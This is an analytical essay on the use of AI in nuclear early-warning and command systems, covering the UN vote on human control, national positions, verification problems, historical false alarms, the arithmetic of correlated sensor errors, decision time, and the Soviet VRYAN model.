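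The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN, six nuclear-armed states voted no, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Much of what is known about why states outside the Western group voted as they did comes from *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis by RSIS, a research school in Singapore. It paraphrases the governments' statements.

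| State | Vote | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain, France | No | The text says too little about the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | No | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons, according to RSIS |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignores risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
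| India | Abstained | None in RSIS's account |
| Israel, North Korea | No | None in RSIS's account |

China's entry is hard to interpret because Russia and the Western states gave different reasons. China might have wanted more said about AI's benefits, a discussion among the nuclear powers first, or both.

The Western complaint has some basis in the text, which mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament but not for detecting attacks. Countries without nuclear weapons raised similar points. Japan abstained because it wanted the text to better balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also abstained on a paragraph that it thought confused general computer faults with weaknesses specific to AI.

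Egypt also voted yes but complained that the text had been weakened to win over nuclear-armed states that "still elected to turn their back". It objected to the word "possible" in the title too, saying the risks were real.

The three Western governments may also have disliked the resolution's scope. They had promised human control of "critical" actions, but the resolution demands human control of whole systems. This is an inference, because their joint statement mentions only the resolution's omission of AI's benefits.

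In the First Committee, the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The broader resolution passed by 166 votes to 5. Britain and France were not among the five opponents, so their objection to the nuclear resolution was probably more specific.

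The divide remained in late 2026. In November, opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether any future rules would be binding. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers did not attend.

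### China and the ability to retaliate

Neither the sentence that Xi endorsed nor China's abstention shows how far Chinese officials trust AI to detect an attack. Diplomats wrote or approved both, and the officers who run China's warning system may have different views. China's nuclear posture offers some indirect evidence about its incentives.

China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it relies on having enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that how states use AI will depend largely on how confident they are that they can retaliate. A government that is sure it can has little reason to take serious risks to act faster, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be tempted to automate more.

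AI could itself weaken that confidence. The article describes how drones, along with software that quickly combines intelligence, could track mobile missile launchers in near real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages could also give early warning of nuclear-armed submarines. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to do this, they might want faster warning so they could launch before their missiles were destroyed.

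China might set its warning software to be more sensitive, because a country that worries about losing a small arsenal could consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm. Chinese crews would then have more false alarms to catch, so a reliable second sensor would be especially valuable to them.

The American delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. The build-up alarms Washington, but if the article is right, more survivable weapons should make Chinese leaders less inclined to rely on risky automation. The theory has had little testing, however, and its author acknowledges that evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is "nascent" at best.

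### Russia

Russia's stated objection to the UN resolution was about who should discuss the subject first, which reveals little about its view of AI in early warning. Its weapons programmes show more willingness to remove people from some parts of nuclear operations. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear weapon. The United States said Russia was testing it while the First Committee met in 2025. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

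In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

Poseidon, an uncrewed weapon, is weak evidence about automated warning because it does not decide whether an attack is under way. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, is more relevant because it monitored for nuclear explosions. Both systems suggest that Moscow has worried about whether it could retaliate after a surprise attack. The article suggests that militaries with a real fear of losing their leaders might, in theory, be more likely to automate warning fully.

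Russia also has reasons to be cautious. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and a fully automated alarm would reduce that control. The Soviet satellite system's false alarm in 1983 also showed Russian officers what can go wrong. It is uncertain whether these reasons outweigh the fear of a surprise attack, because Russia addressed neither when it explained its UN vote.

### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

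Britain and France have described human control as long-standing policy, but their joint position with the United States does not rule out AI in early warning. The House of Lords committee called for a ban on AI in NC3, and two years later the British government voted against a non-binding text that would have allowed such use under human oversight.

Pakistan's objection about risks outside NC3 resembles Shanahan's concern that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could influence a nuclear decision. This risk matters in South Asia because missiles could cross the border in minutes, so leaders would rely heavily on what they believed before a launch. Pakistan's other point, that nuclear states disclose different amounts about their systems, could be a fair request for flexible rules or a reason to avoid disclosure.

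India's abstention is less informative. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction but says rivalry and uneven commitments limit its effect. The commentary is not a statement of the Indian government's position.

### What the pledges leave out

A president who orders a nuclear strike because software has mistaken a space launch for an attack has still made the decision personally. The order would satisfy the American-Chinese statement in full. The other texts go further, but how much further depends on words that nobody has defined. The following table applies each text to four steps, on a plain reading of its wording:

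| Step | American, British and French pledges | American-Chinese statement | UN resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter discards sensor data | Covered only if this is a "critical" action | Not covered | Requires oversight of the system, but not necessarily of each discard |
| Software labels an event as an attack | Probably covered, since this informs the decision | Not covered | Requires oversight, but does not say that a person must check the label |
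| Software recommends a response | Probably covered | Not covered if a leader makes the choice | Requires oversight, but allows recommendations |
| A leader orders nuclear use | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The word "critical" is the most open to interpretation. A government could argue that a filter is a minor technical aid because people judge whatever it lets through. But a filter that removes the only sign of an attack, or lets through a convincing false one, affects every later step. The texts contain no test for deciding whether a filter counts as critical.

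People can read the American promise very differently. McGuire told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" would be "profoundly wrong" because AI will greatly help early warning and detection. He considers it essential that the president be the one who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But the promise also covers "informing" that decision, so AI could do much of the critical work beforehand only if people still checked it.

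The UN's phrase "autonomously initiate decisions", by contrast, could cover more than its supporters intended. An automatic missile alert starts a series of calls that may reach the president. If that counts as initiating a decision, the phrase would apply to a practice that the American warning rules already seem to allow. If the phrase covers only an automatic launch, it adds little to the earlier pledges. The resolution does not mention early warning by name, so the text does not settle which reading is correct.

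Switzerland told the First Committee that the resolution did not account for the specifics of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS raises similar questions about what counts as control or oversight, and who is accountable when systems are secret. These questions were still open in November 2026, when Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that states' agreements had to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

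### Whether a wider rule could be verified

The United States, Russia and China could agree to a stricter rule that no leader be told of an attack until an officer has compared the satellite and radar data without AI's help. This would close much of the gap in the existing pledges, but each government would need some way to know that the others were complying.

Older arms control agreements mostly limited things people could count. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on missiles. That treaty, the last to cap the two largest arsenals, expired in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Warning software can't be observed this way, because the same computers in the same building could run a simple filter or a model that judges whether an attack is real.

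If inspectors examined the software itself, a rival would learn from the code, training data and alarm settings which attacks the system was likely to miss. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". Warning systems are among the last uses a government would disclose.

Even if inspectors had full access to the warning software, a government could install a different version after they left. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again later, but this works only if they can trust the computer that produces the fingerprint. Warning software also needs updates as missiles change, so a new fingerprint would not prove cheating, and inspectors would have to examine every update.

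Governments could instead check what officers do. One might invite observers to an exercise in which officers had to confirm an alarm using the separate sensors. This would reveal less about the software, but officers could follow the rule only while observers were present. They might also look at the raw data as the rule required but accept the machine's answer anyway, which inspecting the code could not detect.

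The existing pledges also lack verification, but most leaders do not want what they prohibit. A leader who wants to control escalation has little reason to let software start a nuclear war. Limiting AI in warning systems is harder because commanders expect the AI to bring benefits. A side that believed AI could detect attacks sooner would have reason to cheat and to suspect the other side of cheating.

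This suggests that states might keep a narrower promise without inspections, namely that at least one trained person would confirm an attack before a leader was asked to respond. Most governments have a strong interest in doing this, because a false alarm could destroy them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that human involvement in early warning could be a shared interest of the United States and China. Such a promise would extend human control to the assessment, though a crew could still trust bad software.

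### Measures that need less trust

Rival states developed confidence-building measures during the Cold War because they shared an interest in avoiding accidental wars. These measures do not require anyone to inspect secret software, but their usefulness for AI in nuclear warning varies.

Notifications are the most familiar measure. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and in 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to do the same for ballistic missile tests. A crew that knows about a launch in advance is less likely to mistake it for an attack, whatever software it uses. Each country can also privately test its software on announced launches, which it knows are not attacks. States could go further and tell each other when a major warning system was out of service or had produced a false alarm, although they would be reluctant to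 reveal a weakness during a crisis.

States would give up even less by agreeing on shared definitions. RSIS uses "AI" to mean software trained on large datasets and excludes programs that follow fixed rules, whereas participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop included such programs. If a government said that it had no AI in its warning system, a rival using the wider definition could reasonably think it was lying. There is a precedent for agreeing on terms, since China led the five NPT nuclear powers in producing a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. Adding entries for "human control", "early warning" and "decision support" would make later promises easier to compare without limiting anyone's weapons.

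Exchanges about testing could reduce the risk more directly. Without sharing code or test scores, officials could explain how they measure false alarms, what they do when sensors disagree and how they train crews to question a result. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may trust it too little after it has improved. That is a reason to start early, since hearing about another country's failures could help officers avoid trusting a new system too much. A government could describe careful tests that it does not carry out, so these exchanges would work best between specialists who met often enough to notice inconsistencies.

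The article also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give states a forum to share information about how they deploy machine-learning systems. If a drone came close to a government's missile submarines, for instance, that government could ask about it before its analysts treated the approach as preparation for an attack. The agreement would help states interpret the events that warning systems observe, but it would not address faults in the warning software.

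Some of this work could start from existing agreements and meetings. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to the article. The General Assembly's broader resolution on military AI provided for three days of informal discussions among states in Geneva, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The five recognised nuclear powers could report at NPT meetings, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

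Private talks among the nuclear powers on how AI could help or harm early warning would be a more promising arrangement, because they would address two objections to the resolution. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to talk among themselves before the General Assembly took up the subject, and the Western states wanted more attention to AI's benefits. The talks could start with definitions and testing, which require no access to secret systems. If governments refused even that, it would be harder to believe that they opposed the resolution mainly because of the forum and the wording.

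## Whether AI would make warning more accurate and buy leaders time

Supporters of using AI in early warning expect it to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. Saltini and colleagues assume that software combining data from several sensors will cut false positives and confirm threats faster. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports similar hopes among the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviewees. The best public evidence on accuracy comes from past false alarms, because investigators have worked out, at least roughly, what caused them.

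### What went wrong in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by phone that 250 missiles were coming, then in a second call that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, explains that software simulating a Soviet attack had somehow moved from a computer test to the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real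 Thing* gives the more familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

AI could easily have made this false alarm worse. Programmers had designed the data to look like an attack, so a classifier given only the display data would probably have labeled it a real one. If the classifier had been trained on simulated attacks, the test data might have matched its training data more closely than any other input it received. Comparing the display with satellite and radar data exposed the error. AI could make that comparison quickly, but so could a much simpler program, and either would need its own connection to the sensors.

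A faulty chip set off the false alarms of June 1980. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, a Pentagon display later showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

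Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. AI that combined the conflicting counts into a single estimate would have hidden that last clue from the officers.

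On the other hand, a faulty chip is the kind of problem that Agahi hopes AI will detect. NORAD made do with simpler remedies. It changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack report, added error-checking code and installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Software was not a sure remedy either. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch any repeat of the error, but it missed the one on 6 June and the bomber crews started their engines again.

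In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five American missile launches. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensor. This could happen only in a rare alignment near the equinox. Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked satellite warnings, decided the alarm was false because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles.

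A classifier might not have done as well as Petrov that night, because the satellites had joined the Soviet command system only that year and would have provided few examples of such reflections to learn from. A classifier might do much better today, because Russia has since built up a large record of natural events that confuse its sensors. But the Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem by assigning another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one always had a view free of reflections. Petrov's reasoning was also unreliable, since it would have led him to dismiss a real five-missile attack.

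In January 1995, Russian radar officers correctly detected a rocket off the coast of Norway, but its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Advance notice of the launch had never reached the radar crews, probably because of a bureaucratic error, according to the Nuclear Museum. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who considered this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but adds that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake.

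Software that compared the rocket with known missiles might also have picked a Trident as the closest match. Checking launch notices would have helped only if someone had given the software the notice, and in that case the crews could have read it themselves.

AI therefore looks most useful for recognizing equipment faults and natural events that engineers have already recorded, and least useful when misleading data looks like a real attack. Developers could test this by running their software on whatever sensor data survives from these incidents, after removing all similar cases from its training data. A program that identified the 1983 reflections without having seen any others would give AI's supporters strong evidence.

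### How likely an alarm is to be real

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 formal conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and four threat assessment conferences, the next level up. The causes of those four were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, a falling rocket body, and a Soviet training exercise in which submarines launched four missiles.

A simple calculation shows what such alarms are worth. Assume that a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system would detect 99 percent of attacks. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In an average year there would be 0.00099 real alarms (0.001 × 0.99) and one false one. The share of alarms that are real is then:

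0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.1 percent

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 999 times in 1,000 but would miss the one real attack. Brown told Carter in his memo that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored". Reducing false alarms would therefore also make a real warning easier to believe.

A second sensor that works on a different principle might wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000, or 0.001 a year. If it also detects 99 percent of attacks, it would confirm about 0.00098 real alarms a year, so an alarm it confirms would be real about half the time.

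Suppose instead that the same flawed AI model processes both feeds, and that when it misreads one, it has a 10 percent chance of misreading the other too. This would produce 0.1 false double alarms a year, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to about 1 percent. The officers would still see two sensors agreeing, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

AI might also reduce the number of false alarms in the first place. The table shows what happens if it cuts them tenfold:

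| Design of the system | False alarms a year from the first sensor | How often the second feed wrongly agrees | Chance that a double alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter, independent feeds | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |
| Old filter's error rate, shared flawed model | 1 | 1 in 10 | About 1% |
| Better filter, independent feeds | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
| Better filter, shared flawed model | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | About 9% |

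A filter that is ten times better is valuable if the two feeds stay independent. If both feeds get the improvement from the same model, officers could see fewer alarms but have less reason to believe an alarm from both feeds than they had with the old filter. In this example, the gain disappears once the feeds wrongly agree more than ten times as often.

Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether a warning was real. This would help only if the models made different mistakes, as with the three algorithms that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Even models from different companies could make the same mistakes if they were all trained on the same simulated attacks.

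The results depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, a double alarm from independent sensors would be real only about 9 percent of the time. In a severe crisis the chance would be higher, and the same alarm would be more likely to be real. Requiring two sensors to agree also lowers the share of attacks detected from 99 to about 98 percent. But whatever the chance of an attack, a double alarm is more credible when the feeds are independent than when they share a flawed model.

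Evaluators would therefore need to measure how often a system's satellite and radar feeds are wrong together, which an overall accuracy score does not show. Two tests would not require a real attack. Evaluators could give the software corrupted satellite data and clean radar data, then count how often its reading of the radar data also changed. They could also run new software alongside the old for several years without showing its output to the crews, and compare the false alarms.

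### Learning from attacks that have never happened

Engineers can check whether warning software reduces false alarms much more easily than whether it would recognise a real attack, because they have far more data on other events than on nuclear attacks. Scharre's objection that there is no training data for nuclear war holds for attacks but not for launches. Missile tests, space launches and conventional wars all produce heat signatures, flight paths and radar tracks, and engineers know what the announced launches were. Sensors also record vast numbers of sunlit clouds and other harmless events.

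Test launches can show whether software identifies a missile's type, predicts where it will land and can handle an old satellite or a new engine. Occasionally they also supply a hard case. In a Soviet exercise in March 1980, the early track of one of the four missiles appeared to threaten an unusual area, and the ambiguity led to a threat assessment conference. But test launches cannot show how a program would behave if half its data suddenly disappeared.

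Simulated data can fill some of the gap. Engineers can generate attacks of any size, remove sensors one at a time or put the sun at the worst angle. Shaw and colleagues write that AI would need such data to improve confidence in warnings, and one of their interviewees urged great care in creating and validating it. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. A Soviet simulation built before 1983 would probably have left out the reflections that caused that year's false alarm, because the satellite system's designers had chosen its viewing angle to keep sunlight out. A program could score perfectly on thousands of simulated attacks after learning mostly how the simulator works.

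Simulated attack data also has to be kept out of the live warning system. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre with no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Developers who train and update AI on simulated attacks would need an equally strict separation, because they would produce far more of this data than a 1970s test programme did.

Scharre argued more broadly in January 2025 that people can respond flexibly to new conditions "and AI can't". According to Breaking Defense, he said that AI systems are "effectively blind" outside their training data, and that a program might work well in peacetime but fail in a crisis. As a general statement about AI, this is out of date. The best models of late 2026 solve research problems that nobody had solved before, so they can handle some kinds of novelty.

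The claim still partly holds for early warning. A warning crew has only minutes and may not learn whether an attack is real until warheads land or fail to arrive, whereas a researcher using a language model on a new problem can usually check the answer and let the model try again. A language model's success in mathematics also does not show that a small infrared classifier will recognise an unfamiliar missile. No public test has compared current models with crews on unfamiliar warning data.

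People might not do better than AI, since they have no experience of nuclear war either. Keeping the older software would not avoid the problem. Horowitz and colleagues noted that rule-based programs also tend to perform poorly in new situations, because they can only follow the rules they have been given.

A fair test would withhold a whole category of event, such as every launch of one missile type, from the software's training data. Evaluators would then show that category to the software and to experienced crews who had also never seen it. The most important result would be how often each was confidently wrong. A program that reported "unknown object" would have handled the unfamiliar launch safely, as long as the crew still had time to investigate.

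### How much time there is

No government has published a current minute-by-minute timetable for responding to an attack. Older figures allow a rough one, but they may not match today's equipment.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to Hart and Goldwater. The National Security Archive reports that the early-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites developed in the late 1960s gave 25 to 30. Brzezinski understood in 1979 that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

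Submarines can fire from much closer. Lowther and McGiffin put the flight time of submarine-launched missiles at about 15 minutes, and a coastal radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning. In October 1979, when a radar mistook the falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, the Pentagon phoned Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

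| Stage | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total flight time | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes, or less from close to shore |
| Time left when satellites detect it | 25 to 30 minutes | Most of the flight |
| Time left when radar detects it | About 15 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes |
| President's time to decide | 3 to 7 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes, if that much remains |
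| Time left for everything else after radar detection | 8 to 12 minutes | At most 4 minutes, possibly none |

"Everything else" includes checking the radar data, holding the conference calls, sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos. The last row is the radar's warning time minus the president's time.

In the land-based case, the longest wait is for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon. Faster software cannot shorten that wait, but it could save time on tasks that people perform, such as comparing reports, ruling out known launches and preparing the briefing. In June 1980, officers recognised the error within minutes, but the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, which is longer than a land-based missile's flight. Much of the delay came from people consulting each other and following procedures. Software that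 showed every command post the same raw sensor data might have shortened it, but so might a better phone line. After the incident, the command posts got voice circuits that stayed open all the time.

Acting on the satellite data without waiting for the radar would save the most time, and in a land-based attack it could give a leader ten minutes or more. Leaders would be more tempted to do this as the software improved, particularly if it reported high confidence from the satellite data alone. But in the example above, relying on one sensor would reduce the chance that an alarm was real from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. AI would have to cut false alarms about a thousandfold to make one sensor as trustworthy as two independent ones.

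The Soviet Union faced a similar choice when it added satellites to its early-warning radars. Forden and colleagues write that the radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the satellites did not significantly change the time leaders had to decide, because the country had no radars abroad to confirm an attack early. Podvig worked on both studies, and they are consistent if "warning" starts at the first sign of an attack and "decision time" starts when leaders have enough confirmation to act. Supporters of AI who promise extra minutes need to specify which of the two they mean.

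To find out how many minutes AI would save, the military could run repeated exercises with and without it, using the same crews and the same mix of false alarms and simulated attacks. Observers would record when the first sensor reacted, when the crew reached the right conclusion and when the person playing the president heard it. Measuring only the software's processing speed would miss most of the delay.

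### Who would get the extra minutes

If AI saved three minutes, then in the simplest case the president would hear three minutes earlier and have three more minutes to think. Mineiro's argument for AI relies on this, and Horowitz and colleagues also thought that well-designed automation could give leaders more time. The deadline depends on when the incoming missiles would land, so faster assessment would not by itself bring it forward.

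But officials could spend the minutes saved on other things. If AI speeds up planning, as STRATCOM's commanders hope, it might also produce more options, and briefing the president on them could take up the extra time. Letting one system both assess the attack and prepare the response might save a minute or two but remove the independent judgement between those steps. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the two responsibilities separate, and nobody they consulted disagreed.

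Extra minutes could also make launching on warning possible where it is now impossible. In the worst submarine attack in the table, the president has no time to respond before impact and would have to ride out the attack. If AI saved three minutes, the president might have just enough time to order a launch, with advisers urging a quick decision before the attack destroyed the country's own missiles.

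Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains why planning to launch on warning is dangerous. A country that does so has to design its procedures for speed. They run the same way whether or not the attack is real, so nothing in the procedures indicates a mistake. Podvig writes elsewhere that with so little time, assessment and decision-making have to be "almost automatic".

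He concluded that improving Russia's early-warning system would be more likely to raise the risk of an accident than to lower it. This seems to contradict his earlier article with Forden and Postol, which warned that the decay of Russia's radars and satellites was increasing the danger of accidental war. Both can be right, because the effect of better warning depends on what leaders would do with it. A poor system is more dangerous than a good one if leaders are determined to launch on warning, but if its flaws make them give up that option, improving the system might bring it back.

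The same trade-off applies to AI. The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how many false alarms reach a leader and how likely the leader is to act on one. If AI cut the false alarms that reached the president by 90 percent, but the president became ten times as likely to act on each one that remained, the risk would be unchanged. Some increase in trust would be reasonable if the alarms were more reliable, but trust might rise more than the improvement justified.

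Both tendencies appeared during the Cold War. The United States built an option to launch under attack into its war plans in the late 1970s, and Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, believed that this weakened older safeguards such as confirming that an attack was under way. After the false alarms of June 1980, however, Strategic Air Command deliberately slowed its response to warnings. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, but the new rules required him, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors.

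Speed can also backfire because faster alarms would trigger military precautions sooner, before anyone had time to find a mistake. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC) alerted its crews as a precaution within two minutes of the first false warning on its displays, though no bomber took off. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond with one of theirs. A Pentagon official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

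Soviet leaders had less reason to hurry. Podvig writes that their normal procedure was to issue a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible, and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. They accepted losing many missiles because they expected enough to survive. Russia's published doctrine has since moved towards launching on warning. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version extends this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the procedures have probably stayed much the same and that the wording may be meant to leave attackers uncertain. If he is wrong, AI that made Russian commanders more confident in their data could directly affect when they launched.

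A congressional committee with the right clearances could find out how the saved time was used by comparing the plans from before and after AI entered the warning system. It would check how long the president had to decide, whether a launch still required confirmation from a second sensor, and which kinds of attack allowed a launch before impact. If the president had more time and the other two rules had not changed, AI would have done what its supporters promise. If the plans had added new opportunities to launch on warning, the military would have used at least some of the saved time to make a faster launch possible.

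## Whether AI can judge an adversary's intentions

Sensors can show a president that Russian missile launchers have left their garrisons, but not why. The crews may be preparing to fire, hiding from an attack that Moscow fears, or taking part in an exercise.

Judging intent is harder for software than detecting a missile. Satellites and radar can confirm a launch, but no instrument can detect what a leader has decided, and the leader may not have decided yet. An adversary can also learn which signs its rivals look for, then hide or fake them. Software also has only a handful of serious nuclear crises to learn from, none of which ended in nuclear war, and knowing how a crisis ended does not settle what its leaders intended.

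### Peters's case for modelling an enemy's reactions

Robert Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI to help predict how enemies would react, but leave all decisions about military action to people. Peters is acting director of a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

In Peters's main example, the United States is at war with China, and planners are considering a conventional strike on a naval base on the island of Hainan. They give an AI model profiles of Chinese leaders, the forces on each side, China's assumed objectives and how much each country has at stake. The model might then estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 percent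 chance of one on Hawaii. Peters made up these numbers as an illustration. If China had already used nuclear weapons, a commander could also ask the model which American nuclear response was most likely to end the war. In both cases, the model's answer would be "a single input" among others.

Peters argues that if AI models can predict an adversary's intentions better than humans can, not using them would be irresponsible. He gives no evidence that they can, but he is right to compare them with humans, because a commander without a model would still rely on somebody's guess. Using a model also requires people to write down their assumptions, which colleagues can then challenge.

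One weakness is that the planners have to supply China's objectives, which are a large part of what they want to know. If they wrongly assumed that Beijing would accept losing the base, the model's forecast would be based on that mistake.

The percentages would also be nearly impossible to check. In the example, the estimated chance of a nuclear response is 12 percent. American forces would have to carry out 24 such strikes without a nuclear response before anyone could reject that estimate with 95 percent confidence.

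Peters writes about wartime choices, but planners could also use the same kind of model for strategic warning, by asking it whether China was about to attack. The Soviet Union tried something similar with much cruder software.

### The Soviet computer model

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015.

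VRYAN compared the two countries' overall power. Its 40,000 weighted pieces of data reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, using secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves among other things. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it:

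| Soviet score | How Soviet officials read it |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | Close to the danger level (the model's result in 1984) |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior: the KGB and the military would tell leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Board wrote that the program was also meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified. A misleading score could therefore have been extremely dangerous.

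VRYAN measured Soviet weakness relative to the United States, not what American leaders intended. KGB analysts treated that weakness as a warning of American aggression because they assumed that the United States might attack if it became far stronger. They had no past attacks against which to test the threshold of 40. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union, even in the years before 1949 when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

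The VRYAN model's influence on the war scare of 1983 is uncertain. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Board thought the model had probably influenced Soviet leaders, who received reports from it about once a month. Most of them had trained as engineers, and a number that looked scientific may have impressed them. But the Board could not tell how much the model affected their thinking, and found no evidence that they had based any contingency plans on it.

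The score of 45 also dates from 1984, after the exercise. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe that, by their calculations, cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. VRYAN therefore shows that a government may use a computer to judge whether its enemy is going to attack, but it doesn't show that the computer nearly caused a war.

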